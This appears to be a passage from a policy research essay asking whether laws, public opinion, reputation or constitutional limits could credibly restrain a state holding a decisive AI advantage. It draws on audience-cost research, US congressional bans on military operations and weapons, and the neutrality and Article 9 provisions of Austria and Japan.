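Defenders of audience cost theory reply that it predicts the absence of punished leaders. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) explains that rational leaders are less likely to make an empty threat when they expect a larger audience cost, so historians can observe only the cases in which leaders expected to escape punishment. Some scholars have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason.

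Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to get round this by fitting a model of crisis behaviour to data on disputes and estimating the audience costs that best explained how states had acted. Regime type mattered, but so did a free press, the rules for appointing and removing the executive, and historical rivalries. Larger audience costs encouraged a country to start disputes, because it could expect its opponent to give way. They also discouraged its opponents from starting disputes, and this effect was stronger, so larger costs everywhere would bring more peace overall. These estimates depend on the model, which already assumes that audience costs influence leaders. The model is also about backing down, so its results cannot simply be applied to leaders who attack.

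The selection argument does apply to promises of peace. If breaking them hurt leaders politically, leaders would do so mainly when they had a good excuse. Two of Levy and colleagues' examples fit this pattern. Abraham Lincoln said in his 1861 inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the South, and repeated the policy after Confederate forces bombarded Fort Sumter in April. By the end of June he had authorised an attack on Manassas, in Virginia. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and took the country into it the following year. Both presidents could point to an enemy that had attacked first, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a president who broke a promise of restraint without provocation. It is more relevant to a rival whose own sabotage or cyberattacks might give the leader an excuse.

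### Whether a law costs more to break than a speech

A law might raise the penalty for breaking a promise by making the breach harder to deny. Levy and colleagues suspect that their respondents heard the promise to stay out as a promise to stay out "at this time", so sending troops later did not seem to flatly contradict it. The threat, by contrast, specified what would trigger it and what the United States would do. The researchers left it to later work to test whether the public treats "We will not intervene" differently from "under no circumstances will we ever intervene". A statute can name the forbidden act precisely, and it binds presidents who never made the promise.

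Experiments on international law give some support to the idea that legal form matters. Tomz found in 2008 that people were far more likely to oppose a policy if it would violate international law than if the same policy would not. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found in 2016 that Americans' support for drone strikes fell when they read criticism that the strikes were illegal, and that arguments about military effectiveness had less influence. Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) gives the idea less support. In his experiment on trade agreements, learning that the government had broken an agreement mainly affected people without strong opinions on trade. People with strong opinions judged the policy itself, much as Snyder and Borghard would expect.

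Virginia Page Fortna's research on cease-fires, which studied behaviour rather than opinion, found that peace lasts longer after stronger agreements. One possible reason is that breaking a stronger agreement does more damage abroad, but she did not test this directly. States may also make stronger agreements when they already mean to keep them.

These studies concern treaties, cease-fires and international rules. None compares a president who breaks a domestic statute with one who breaks a spoken promise, so it is a guess that breaking a statute would bring a larger penalty. Chaudoin's result suggests that a law would help most with people who have no firm view about using AI against a foreign power, because it could sway them. That may be a large group at present, but far more people would have made up their minds by the time a government had an opportunity to dominate its rivals.

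A law can also reduce the penalty for abandoning restraint. A president who breaks a spoken promise has plainly broken it, but one who persuades the legislature to repeal a ban has followed the rules, and voters who value legality may have no objection. Exceptions have a similar effect. If the ban allows "defensive" uses, a lawyer's opinion that the attack was defensive gives supporters a respectable reason to accept it. From a rival's point of view, escaping a plain promise with no exceptions might therefore bring a heavier penalty than escaping a long statute full of them.

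### Loss of trust abroad

Foreign governments could also punish a state that breaks its word, by refusing to believe it again or by refusing to cooperate with it. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) investigated the first response. They argue that a state making demands must persuade its target that it will punish defiance and will not punish compliance. Greater power makes the threat more believable but the assurance less so, so powerful states particularly need a reputation for restraint.

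In a survey experiment, a nationally representative sample of Americans read about a coercive dispute with China. Respondents judged whether China would keep contesting the American military presence even if the United States accepted its demand. On a five-point scale, greater Chinese power lowered belief in China's assurance by about 0.18 points, while a good reputation raised it by 0.34. A good reputation therefore more than offset the extra power in the story. But the power gap between a state with a decisive advantage and its rivals would be far larger than anything respondents had in mind, and no experiment shows that reputation could offset a gap that large.

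Another limitation of the experiment was that China's bad reputation came with a history of more aggressive behaviour, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression instead of the broken commitments. A May 2024 survey of 1,515 American adults separated the two. Respondents read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s, by China in some versions and by Japan in others. With the build-up held constant, half of them also learned that it departed from the country's earlier commitment, to a peaceful rise in China's case and to military restraint in Japan's.

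Americans evidently make allowances for an ally that breaks a commitment. Learning of the broken commitment reduced respondents' belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share who thought they would probably believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, average belief fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

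The loss of belief had little effect on respondents' other attitudes. They also said whether they supported the build-up, whether they wanted their government to work with the country, and whether they trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant penalty. Respondents were not significantly less willing to work with the country, and losing cooperation is what would hurt a leading state. The penalty was no larger for China than for Japan on any of these measures.

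If other countries' publics think like the Americans surveyed, the leading state's allies would be the most forgiving of a broken promise, although they have the most to withhold. The United States relies on its allies for military bases, markets and parts of its chip supply. Its rivals would judge it most harshly, but they have less trust and cooperation to withdraw. Governments may react differently from survey respondents, because an ally's foreign ministry would have to consider whether its own country might be the next target, while a member of the public reading about a distant build-up would not.

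Distrust can still hurt a strong state in ordinary diplomacy. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time. He argues that targets often resist because they expect to be punished even if they comply, and traces this through efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. A state with a record of broken promises would find it harder to get concessions without fighting. That gives a leading state a selfish reason to keep its word, as long as it prefers a concession to a fight.

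### A leader that no longer depends on others

A decisive strategic advantage would weaken nearly all of these penalties. Governments punish one another's broken promises because they expect to deal with one another again, and a dominant state might no longer need to. Patell and Guest therefore doubt that reputational penalties would be enough, but they do not think these would fall to zero. A dominant state that ruled by force would give up the chance to prosper as an admired leader, and force might gain it little, since it could perhaps get most of what it wanted simply by outgrowing its rivals.

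Voters would keep their power for longer, since a military advantage over other countries does not by itself abolish elections. But the penalty has to satisfy V_D ≤ m. A fall of about 10 points in approval, which one experiment found and a replication did not, is small compared with permanent dominance over every other state. It might stop a president who was only slightly tempted, or who faced a close election. It might also discourage smaller abuses, such as using an AI advantage to extract trade concessions, where the gain is modest and the leader still needs other countries' goodwill. The penalties would also be strongest before the advantage is complete, which is when a rival decides whether to attack, but the rival cannot infer from this alone what will happen afterwards.

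In the earlier example of layered limits, a ban and a required vote, both exposed to the same override, failed against a determined government 40% of the time, and the rival would attack unless that figure was 25% or less. Public opinion would therefore have to stop at least three of every eight attempts that got past the law. If it stopped only one in five, the failure rate would fall to 32%, and the rival would still attack.

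Even that calculation treats public opinion as independent of the legal limits, which it probably would not be. A government that cites an emergency to set a law aside would also cite that emergency to voters as new information. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, new information raised approval for breaking the promise back to the level for keeping it.

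## The record of laws that forbid a weapon or an operation

Since the Vietnam War, the US Congress has several times forbidden the executive to carry out a particular military operation, or to develop or test a particular weapon. Presidents obeyed some of these bans, officials secretly evaded one, and Congress repealed two others at a president's request. These bans are the closest precedent for the laws a leading AI state might pass, although Congress was usually trying to end a war or slow an arms race, not to calm another state's fear of attack.

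### How a ban works

A legislature can forbid an act outright or refuse to fund it. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2018) does both. One part forbids underground nuclear tests after September 1996, subject to a condition. The other denies the government any funds to maintain the ability to conduct atmospheric tests, which a 1963 treaty already prohibits.

Presidents sometimes object that limits on military operations intrude on their powers as commander in chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority To Limit U.S. Military Operations in Iraq* discussed that objection when President George W. Bush planned to send more troops to Iraq. The objection is harder to sustain when Congress refuses to fund an operation, because the Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated. According to the Service's *Congressional Use of Funding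 Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces*, Congress has generally found its control of money the most effective way to make a president do something with the armed forces that the president would otherwise refuse. Funding cutoffs have worked much better than the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on presidential uses of force.

A ban depends on domestic officials to enforce it, because a foreign state cannot. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, but prosecutors appear never to have used it. Judges are reluctant to intervene in military matters. In July 1973 a federal judge ordered the United States to stop bombing Cambodia, but higher courts suspended the order and the bombing continued.

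Much of the compliance comes from inside the government, where lawyers and budget officers will not approve a programme they believe is illegal. In the spring of 1976, a ban on aid to Angolan fighters was about to become law. A note attached to a CIA memorandum, the Ford Library's *Effect of S. 2662 on Agency Angola Program*, warned that the timetable might make it "impossible for us to fulfill our commitments", so the agency was evidently planning to obey the ban.

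A ban may expire on a set date, lapse when some event occurs, or last until Congress repeals it. Spending bans usually expire with the annual budget, so a rival cannot be sure from year to year that Congress will renew them. A standing prohibition is more durable because either house can block its repeal. But a spending ban is hard to veto, because Congress can attach it to a budget the president needs.

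### Indochina

Congress first forbade operations that the president did not intend to carry out. A 1969 spending law barred American ground combat troops from Laos and Thailand "in line with the expressed intention of the President", a phrase recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 3, Chapters 10*. Senators John Sherman Cooper and Frank Church then tried to bar ground troops from Cambodia, where President Richard Nixon had sent them in April 1970. The troops left in June, and the ban became law in January 1971.

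Congress passed the 1973 legislation, generally known as the Case-Church Amendment, against President Nixon's wishes. American ground forces had left Vietnam by then, but Nixon was still bombing the Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist insurgents. The law cut off funds for combat in, over or off the shores of North Vietnam, South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia*, the aim was to prevent Nixon from sending troops back or resuming the bombing if North Vietnam violated that year's cease-fire. Nixon vetoed an earlier version that would have stopped the bombing of Cambodia at once, then accepted a cutoff date of 15 August. The bombing ended that day, and nobody was punished because nobody had broken the law.

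America's adversaries gained a great deal from this ban. It removed the threat of bombing that was supposed to hold North Vietnam to the cease-fire, and in 1975 North Vietnam conquered the South without American forces returning. That does not prove that Hanoi trusted the statute, because the North Vietnamese had other reasons to expect the Americans to stay away. Nixon had resigned, the American public was tired of the war, and Congress had cut its aid to South Vietnam, as the Los Angeles Times' *Congress is loath to pull purse strings* recounts.

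### Angola

The next ban concerned a covert operation. In 1975 the CIA was secretly arming two factions in Angola's civil war against a third that had Soviet weapons and Cuban troops. That December the Senate passed an amendment by John Tunney that ended the aid by restricting defence spending. In 1976 Dick Clark's amendment to a foreign aid bill extended the ban, forbidding any assistance to military or paramilitary operations in Angola unless Congress expressly authorised it. Brooklyn College's *Clark Amendment article* notes that historians usually pair the two amendments, although the amendments enlarged Congress's role in different ways.

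No breach led to a prosecution. Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to help the rebel movement UNITA and asked Congress to repeal the ban on aid to rebels in Angola. A House committee refused in May 1981 (Goshko, 1981, *House Panel Refuses to Lift Ban on Aid for Rebels in Angola*). Four years later the Senate voted for repeal, with only 34 members against. When Reagan signed the bill in August 1985, he called its measures "important in signaling American resolve" (Reagan, 1985, *Remarks at the Signing Ceremony*). Soon afterwards the administration briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on a plan to send UNITA $15 million in covert aid, according to The Intercept (2021).

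African governments noticed when the ban ended. In a 1986 resolution, *CM/Res.1018 (XLIII) Rev. 1*, the Organisation of African Unity referred to threats to peace "created by the repeal of the Clark Amendment". However, Cuba had kept its troops in Angola for all nine years of the ban, so it had not reciprocated American restraint.

### Nicaragua and the Iran-Contra affair

The bill that repealed the Clark Amendment also renewed aid to the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua. Congress had been trying to restrict that aid since 1982 through the Boland Amendments, a series of spending limits named after Representative Edward Boland. The Reagan Library's *Boland Amendment Provisions*, a memorandum by White House lawyers, lists them in order:

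- From December 1982, the CIA and the Defense Department could not spend money towards overthrowing the Nicaraguan government or provoking a war between Nicaragua and Honduras.
- From December 1983, Congress allowed $24 million in assistance.
- From October 1984, it forbade direct or indirect support for the Contras by the CIA, the Defense Department or any other "agency or entity" involved in intelligence activity.
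- From August 1985, it provided $27 million in humanitarian aid through the State Department, while the ban on military support continued.

The 1982 version restricted the purpose of the spending, so the administration could keep arming the Contras and say it had another aim. The 1984 version was much stricter but left room for argument about whom it covered. Staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy office in the White House, took over supplying the Contras. They raised money from foreign governments and private donors, and later added profits from secret arms sales to Iran. It was hard to determine whether the NSC staff counted as an entity involved in intelligence, and Congress's report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), devoted a chapter to the question.

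The evasion lasted about two years. It came to light in the autumn of 1986, partly because Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured a member of its crew.

Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who investigated the Iran-Contra affair, concluded in his *Executive Summary* that high-ranking officials had violated laws and executive orders. He charged fourteen people and won eleven convictions, mostly for deceiving Congress or obstructing its inquiries. None was for breaking the Boland Amendments, which carried no criminal penalty. NC State's *More Details of the Iran Contra Scandal* records that appeals courts overturned the convictions of the two best-known National Security Council officials, Oliver North and John Poindexter. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people in December 1992. An official deciding whether to evade a similar ban today could reasonably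 conclude that the main legal danger comes from lying about it afterwards.

### Anti-satellite weapons

The executive complied more readily with bans on weapons, perhaps because a weapons programme needs laboratories, contractors and a budget every year.

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had tested an anti-satellite weapon at least 18 times, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*. The United States was still developing its own, a small missile launched from an F-15 fighter. In 1983 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing in space if other countries did the same. The Heritage Foundation considered this an obvious attempt to keep the Americans from catching up.

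At first, Congress required only that the president certify, before any test against an object in space, that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. Reagan submitted the certification on 20 August 1985 (White House 1985), and on 13 September the missile destroyed an ageing research satellite. Congress then barred further such tests for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from them.

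This ban held even though the president plainly wanted it lifted. The United States had launched two targets into space, but congressional restrictions kept it from completing the test (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own*). In a 1987 report, the White House complained that "major Congressional setbacks" had undermined national security. In an accompanying announcement, it objected that the Soviet Union still had the world's only operational anti-satellite weapon (American Presidency Project, *Statement by Assistant to the President*). The Air Force ended the programme in 1988 (The National Interest, *How the U.S. Air Force 'Killed' a Satellite with a Missile*).

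None of the other bans came as close to mutual restraint. The Soviet Union could have treated the September 1985 test as the end of the bargain, but in 1986 congressional Democrats could still point out that it was not testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*. While Congress was blocking an American test, the Soviet press agency Novosti accused Washington of refusing to join the moratorium and warned that Soviet restraint would end if the test went ahead. Novosti was a propaganda outlet and had good reason to overlook what Congress was doing. Still, its complaint shows how easily a rival can judge a country by what its president requests and ignore what its legislature has refused.

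### Low-yield warheads

The Spratt-Furse provision of 1993 applied before there was anything to test. It banned research and development on nuclear weapons with yields below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's.

President George W. Bush's administration finished a review of nuclear policy in December 2001 and found that the country had to be able to deal with new threats (Medalia, *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*, 2003). In March 2003 the Pentagon asked Congress to lift the ban, claiming that the law had "negatively affected" efforts to counter weapons of mass destruction (Kucia, *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research*). Energy Department officials also argued that the law had kept scientists from advancing their research. Both departments were arguing for repeal and may have exaggerated, but if their claims were even partly true, the ban was restraining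 work that outsiders could hardly have observed.

Bush signed the repeal on 24 November 2003, less than nine months after the Pentagon requested it. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research* reports that the same law authorised up to $6 million for a programme that might begin work on such warheads. CBS News' *Congress Moves To Lift Nuke Ban* reported that Senator John Warner had proposed lifting the whole ban but requiring Congress's approval before development. The final law kept a similar requirement, so Congress retained some control.

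During the debate, a senator quoted by the American Institute of Physics claimed that no nation had developed lower-yield weapons since the ban took effect. Secret research elsewhere would have been hard to detect, and even if the claim was true, it does not show that any country held back because of an American statute.

### Nuclear testing

The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell Amendment of 1992 set out a schedule for ending American nuclear tests. It began with a nine-month halt. For a little over three years after that, the government could conduct up to 15 tests to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons. All underground tests were to stop after 30 September 1996.

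In 1992 the House and the Senate approved separate proposals to restrict nuclear testing, each with an escape clause, and the final law's clause was broader than both. In June the House amended a defence bill to impose a one-year halt to testing that would end if any former Soviet republic tested, according to the League of Conservation Voters (LCV). In August the Senate voted 68 to 26 to add the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell schedule to an energy and water spending bill. Its escape clause referred to the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that followed the Soviet Union, according to the LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban*. Under the final law, a test by any "foreign state" after September 1996 would lift the prohibition.

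India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Under the law's terms, their tests ended the prohibition less than two years after it took effect, even though Russia, the country both chambers had mainly had in mind, had not tested. Yet the United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992. Bill Clinton's administration used none of the 15 tests the law allowed, and later presidents kept up a voluntary moratorium. The head of the agency responsible for American warheads said in 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Computer modelling and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction had replaced explosive tests.

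Supporters of the moratorium also treated it as reversible. In a 1996 debate printed in the Congressional Record, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary credited it with "a significant contribution" to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In the same debate, the administration assured senators in a letter that it could obtain "legislative relief" if it had to carry out tests.

President Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said four days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions (Kanno-Youngs, *Donald Trump’s nuclear test plan won’t include explosions, Energy Secretary confirms*). Other officials have since been less definite. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators that the government had not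 decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions (Republic World, 2026). His colleague Christopher Yeaw told a think tank that "equal basis" meant following the standard set by China and Russia, not a return to huge atmospheric tests (Energy Daily). By August, Yeaw was arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

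As of October 2026 the United States had threatened to test nuclear weapons but had not done so. The explosions it accuses others of conducting are so small that the international monitoring network may miss them. One allegedly took place in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's former test site, but Daryl Kimball's *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the seismic data as inconclusive. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would allow inspections at short notice, but it is not in force, partly because the United States has never ratified it. Washington has been looking for other ways to check for such tests. In September 2026 the NNSA, the agency in charge of American warheads, set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear ones (NNSA, 2026). In October *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie,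 2026) reported that the administration was pressing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites.

### Which bans changed anything

| Ban | In force | How visible a breach would be | Tied to other states' conduct | What the adversary did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Church | From 1973 to the end of the war | Very: bombing and troops | No | North Vietnam conquered the South |
| Clark | 1976–1985 | Not very: covert aid | No | Cuba kept its troops in Angola |
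| Boland | From 1982, in changing forms | Not very: hidden for about two years | No | Nicaragua helped to expose the breach |
| Anti-satellite tests | From 1985 until the programme ended in 1988 | Very: a collision in orbit | Yes, to Soviet tests | The Soviet Union kept its moratorium but threatened to end it |
| Spratt-Furse | 1993–2003 | Hardly at all: laboratory research | No | No clear response |
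| Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell | From 1992; condition met in 1998 | Very for large tests, hardly for tiny ones | Yes, to any foreign test | Russia says it will answer a test with a test |

Some of these laws required what the executive already wanted. The 1969 ban on troops in Laos and Thailand openly restated executive policy, and Congress passed the ban on troops in Cambodia after the troops had left. The limits on nuclear testing changed policy in 1992, when George H. W. Bush signed them despite objecting, but they soon matched what presidents preferred. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, argues that new tests would help Russia and China catch up with the United States, which has tested far more often. In the terms of Patell and Guest's model, an American president had little to gain by breaking the promise. The long moratorium is therefore weak evidence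 of whether a law could hold back a president tempted by permanent dominance.

The bombing cutoff of 1973, the Clark Amendment and the anti-satellite ban are better evidence, because each stopped something that a president wanted to do. The Boland Amendments were a partial success, since they forced the operation out of the CIA but didn't end it. The Congressional Research Service counted 21 proposals that Congress considered to restrict funding for military operations, and only 5 became law. In 1973, Watergate and an unpopular war had weakened the president. A president who was about to win a decisive advantage would probably be much stronger.

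Determined presidents more commonly escaped these laws through repeal. Reagan needed four years to get the Clark Amendment repealed and Bush needed less than three for Spratt-Furse, and neither had to defy the law. The possibility of repeal seriously weakens such laws as reassurance, because the president can then do what was forbidden without legal penalty. A rival therefore has to estimate both whether officials would obey the law and how long the majority behind it will last.

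None of these episodes offers good evidence that a rival took fewer precautions because of an American statute. Other governments seem to have responded mainly to what the United States did. Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would respond in kind if others tested, and did not mention American law. The gains that adversaries made, above all in Indochina, came from bans that required nothing of them in return. Tying a ban to the rival's conduct avoids this problem, and the anti-satellite ban shows that such a ban can work when each side can see whether the other has tested.

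### Uses of software that leave little trace

A forbidden use of AI might be much harder to observe than any test in orbit. A government could plan a disarming strike or search for weaknesses in a rival's command systems using the same data centres, and perhaps the same model, that it used for lawful work. The dispute over Lop Nur suggests that each side might then accuse the other of secret violations, with neither able to prove its innocence. A clause that released one side if the other cheated would give both an excuse to abandon the ban. Such a clause should depend on events that both sides can check, and it should name the countries whose actions can trigger it, so that a third country cannot end the ban as India and Pakistan did.

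Denying funds would also restrain software less than it restrained bombing. The NSC staff had to raise money for the Contras outside the normal budget, and each donor and pilot could expose them. A government that already owns a capable AI system could put it to a forbidden use with no new appropriation and very few people. Funding limits would work better on the expensive stages, such as building a special data centre or buying missile interceptors. Congress already uses such a limit to deny money for the capability to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But AI equipment has so many other uses that Congress could rarely cut off a dangerous capability without losing many of them.

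Bans on testing might fail for a similar reason. The anti-satellite law held up the programme because the Air Force wanted to try its missile on a real target, but AI systems can do much of their practice in simulation, which nuclear laboratories already use for warheads. A ban could apply to the physical parts of an attack, which are easier to watch. Even a strike planned by AI would need missiles, submarines or aircraft to destroy a nuclear arsenal. A cyberattack on command systems would need none of these. A ban on such attacks would be closer to the Boland Amendments, and a rival would have to rely mostly on people inside the government refusing to take part or disclosing the plan.

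Careful drafting can still help. A law for AI should forbid the act itself, whatever its stated purpose, carry its own criminal penalties, and cover every part of the government and anyone acting for it, including contractors and friendly foreign states. Judging by Spratt-Furse, such a law could restrain even invisible work, at least while that work needs the cooperation of a large organisation with lawyers and budgets.

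A law against using an AI system could not easily give rivals as much warning as they would have of a US nuclear test. The United States would need two to three years to resume underground tests after a presidential decision, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a 2012 National Academies study found that environmental, health and safety rules accounted for more of that time than the technical work. Rivals would have time to notice and respond. If Congress repealed a ban on using an AI system that was already running, the government could start using it the next day, and rivals would have had only the time Congress spent debating the repeal to prepare.

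## Constitutional limits adopted to reassure other states

Congress needed only ordinary legislation to repeal the Clark Amendment and the Spratt-Furse provision. A leading state that wanted its promise to outlast a change of majority could put it in its constitution, which is usually much harder to amend than a statute. Austria and Japan have constitutional limits that foreign governments asked for or came to value. The United States' 1898 promise about Cuba was only a resolution of Congress, but it is a rare case of a strong state limiting by law what it would do to a weak one.

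### Binding oneself and binding others

The philosopher Jon Elster compared constitutions to the ropes of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) describes his choice as *precommitment*, in which someone who expects to be tempted later removes the option in advance. A society might do the same by putting some decisions out of reach of a bare majority.

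By the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had come to doubt the comparison between a constitution and Ulysses tied to the mast. People who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as their opponents or later generations, rather than themselves. A society also has nobody outside it to enforce the limits. Its judges and officials hear the same arguments for breaking them as everyone else, whereas Ulysses's sailors had wax in their ears and orders to ignore him.

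The first of these doubts need not trouble a rival. If a president binds a successor for fear of what the successor might do, the rival still gets much of what it wants. The second doubt is more serious, and Tom Ginsburg, a scholar of comparative constitutional law, partly answered it in *Locking in Democracy* (2006). A constitution can give treaties or international law force at home. Foreign states and international bodies that the government does not control can then object to a breach and penalize the government for it. Ginsburg was thinking mainly of new democracies that want to secure their policies against later governments, and such countries usually need good relations with the outsiders watching them.

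### Austria's bargain with Moscow

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France occupied Austria. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union wanted to keep troops there until the powers had settled Germany's future. It also wanted a neutrality clause giving the Allies, and especially itself, a supervisory role, according to Jašić (2025) in *Austrian Permanent Neutrality in the Legal Framework of the EU*. In February 1955 it dropped the condition about Germany and asked instead that Austria stay out of any Western military alliance.

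An Austrian delegation went to Moscow that April and agreed to a memorandum. *Austria's Permanent Neutrality and the United Nations Organization* (1956) sets out the terms. Austria's government would declare perpetual neutrality on the Swiss model, in a form that bound the country internationally. It would put the declaration to parliament after ratifying the State Treaty, which was to end the occupation, and then seek recognition from other countries. It would also ask the Western powers to join in guaranteeing Austria's independence and territory.

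Austria and the four occupying powers signed the State Treaty on 15 May 1955. Austria's parliament passed the neutrality law only after the occupying troops had left, according to Austria in USA's *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*. This constitutional law of 26 October 1955 declares permanent neutrality "of her own free will" and commits the country never to join a military alliance or allow foreign military bases.

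The State Treaty does not mention neutrality. Christoph Bezemek, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Graz, explains that neutrality was an implicit requirement for the treaty, at least on the Soviet side, but that Austria enacted it as its own decision and then informed other countries. This suited a state trying to recover its sovereignty, because a neutrality clause in the treaty could have given Moscow a legal ground for supervising Austrian policy, while a domestic law left Austria to interpret its own promise. According to Country Studies, the Western powers similarly worried that the proposed guarantee would give the Soviet Union an opportunity to intervene, and Moscow dropped the idea.

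Bischof (1992) notes in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955* that Moscow also made major economic concessions. In return it kept Austria out of NATO, which *Hidden Hands and Cross-Purposes* describes as the core of the exchange. Western troops left along with Soviet ones, and neutral Austria and Switzerland now separated NATO members West Germany and Italy. Austria gave up little freedom that it had actually had. The historian Gehler points out that joining an alliance had not been feasible during the occupation, and the government had already been keeping its distance from both blocs. The law extended that policy beyond the occupation, when no foreign army would be there to enforce it.

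The Soviet Union withdrew its army from Austria before the law it had asked for existed, which is some evidence that a domestic legal promise can reassure a great power. But the Soviet Union risked little, because Austria was small and weakly armed, and Soviet troops remained next door in Hungary.

### How Austria's neutrality narrowed

Austria soon departed from the Swiss model. In December 1955 it joined the United Nations, which Switzerland had stayed out of, and the permanent members of the Security Council accepted that Austria would not take part in coercive measures.

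For decades Austria generally interpreted its neutrality broadly, partly because the Soviet Union did. Moscow held that neutrality legally barred close ties with the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Hafner (2015), in *Völker- und europarechtliche Fragen des Beitritts Österreichs*, attributes Austria's position largely to its dependence on Soviet oil and gas. Austria applied for membership in 1989, insisting that it could join and remain neutral. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed the main obstacle.

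The Europeans still wanted Austria to take full part in a common foreign and security policy. In response, the Austrian government sent its embassies a circular that reduced neutrality to three core elements: Austria would not take part in wars, join military alliances or host foreign bases. Voters approved EU membership in June 1994 by 66.6% to 33.4%, and Austria joined the following January.

Parliament also added Article 23f to the constitution, which authorised Austria to take part in the EU's foreign policy, including economic sanctions. Endangering Austria's neutrality was a crime, and Hafner reports that the parties worded the article so that nobody could prosecute ministers for it. A criminal penalty can therefore strengthen a limit, but the main parties can still override it when they agree on a new policy. The government went further in a 2001 security doctrine, which described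 Austria as in effect a non-aligned state, free under international law to restrict or abandon its neutrality. But by 2005 leading politicians were again calling the country neutral.

Parliament did all this without changing the wording of the 1955 law, and the neutrality that remained still had some effect. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, Chancellor Viktor Klima supported the view that the bombing was "necessary and justified". Austria nevertheless closed its airspace, and NATO aircraft had to fly around it. Austria also refused to let France move tanks along the Danube in 1998 and banned flights by coalition aircraft bound for Iraq in 2003. The Kosovo case is particularly useful evidence because the government obstructed a war that its own chancellor thought was right, although making NATO's pilots take a detour did Austria little harm.

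The law's two explicit prohibitions, on alliances and foreign bases, have lasted for more than seventy years. The broader duties that Moscow had read into the law lapsed after Soviet power was lost. Similarly, a rival of a leading AI state may keep only the limits written explicitly into that state's law once the rival loses the power to complain.

### Japan's Article 9

American-led occupation forces drafted Japan's constitution in 1946. Article 9 renounces war and bars Japan from ever maintaining armed forces or any "other war potential". Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, contrasts this ban with public support for stronger defences. Japan has never amended its constitution, but since 1954 it has had armed forces, called the Self-Defense Forces. Governments justified them by arguing that the article could not forbid a country to defend itself. For decades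 they also held that Japan could use force only if someone attacked Japan itself, which ruled out *collective self-defence*, or fighting on behalf of an ally.

In July 2014 the government of Shinzo Abe removed that restriction without amending Article 9. The Cabinet of Japan's *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation* (2014) concedes that the article "appears to prohibit" every use of force in international relations. But it argues that the constitution cannot require Japan to let itself be destroyed, because it also recognizes the people's right to live in peace and to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. A 1972 government document had concluded that Japan could use the minimum force necessary to protect those rights. Abe's cabinet kept this "basic logic" but applied it to new circumstances. It argued that, because of new weapons and shifts in the balance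 of power, an attack on a close partner could now threaten Japan's survival too, and that in such a case Japan could fight.

The decision permitted what earlier cabinets had said the constitution forbade, although each step sounds modest and the cabinet could present the result as continuity. An amendment would have required two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum, while the new interpretation required only a cabinet decision. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which traditionally advised on such questions, was part of the executive, and in 2013 Abe had appointed a diplomat who favoured the change to run it. The Supreme Court had been reluctant since 1959 to rule on highly political questions of defence, which left no institution outside the government willing to insist on the old interpretation.

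Foreign governments did at least see the change coming. The cabinet announced it publicly, and parliament debated the necessary laws for more than 200 hours before approving them in September 2015, over fourteen months after the cabinet's decision. According to *Japan's Security Policy* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the laws allow force under three conditions. An attack on Japan or a close partner must threaten Japan's survival and clearly endanger its people's basic rights. Japan must have no other appropriate means available, and it must use as little force as possible.

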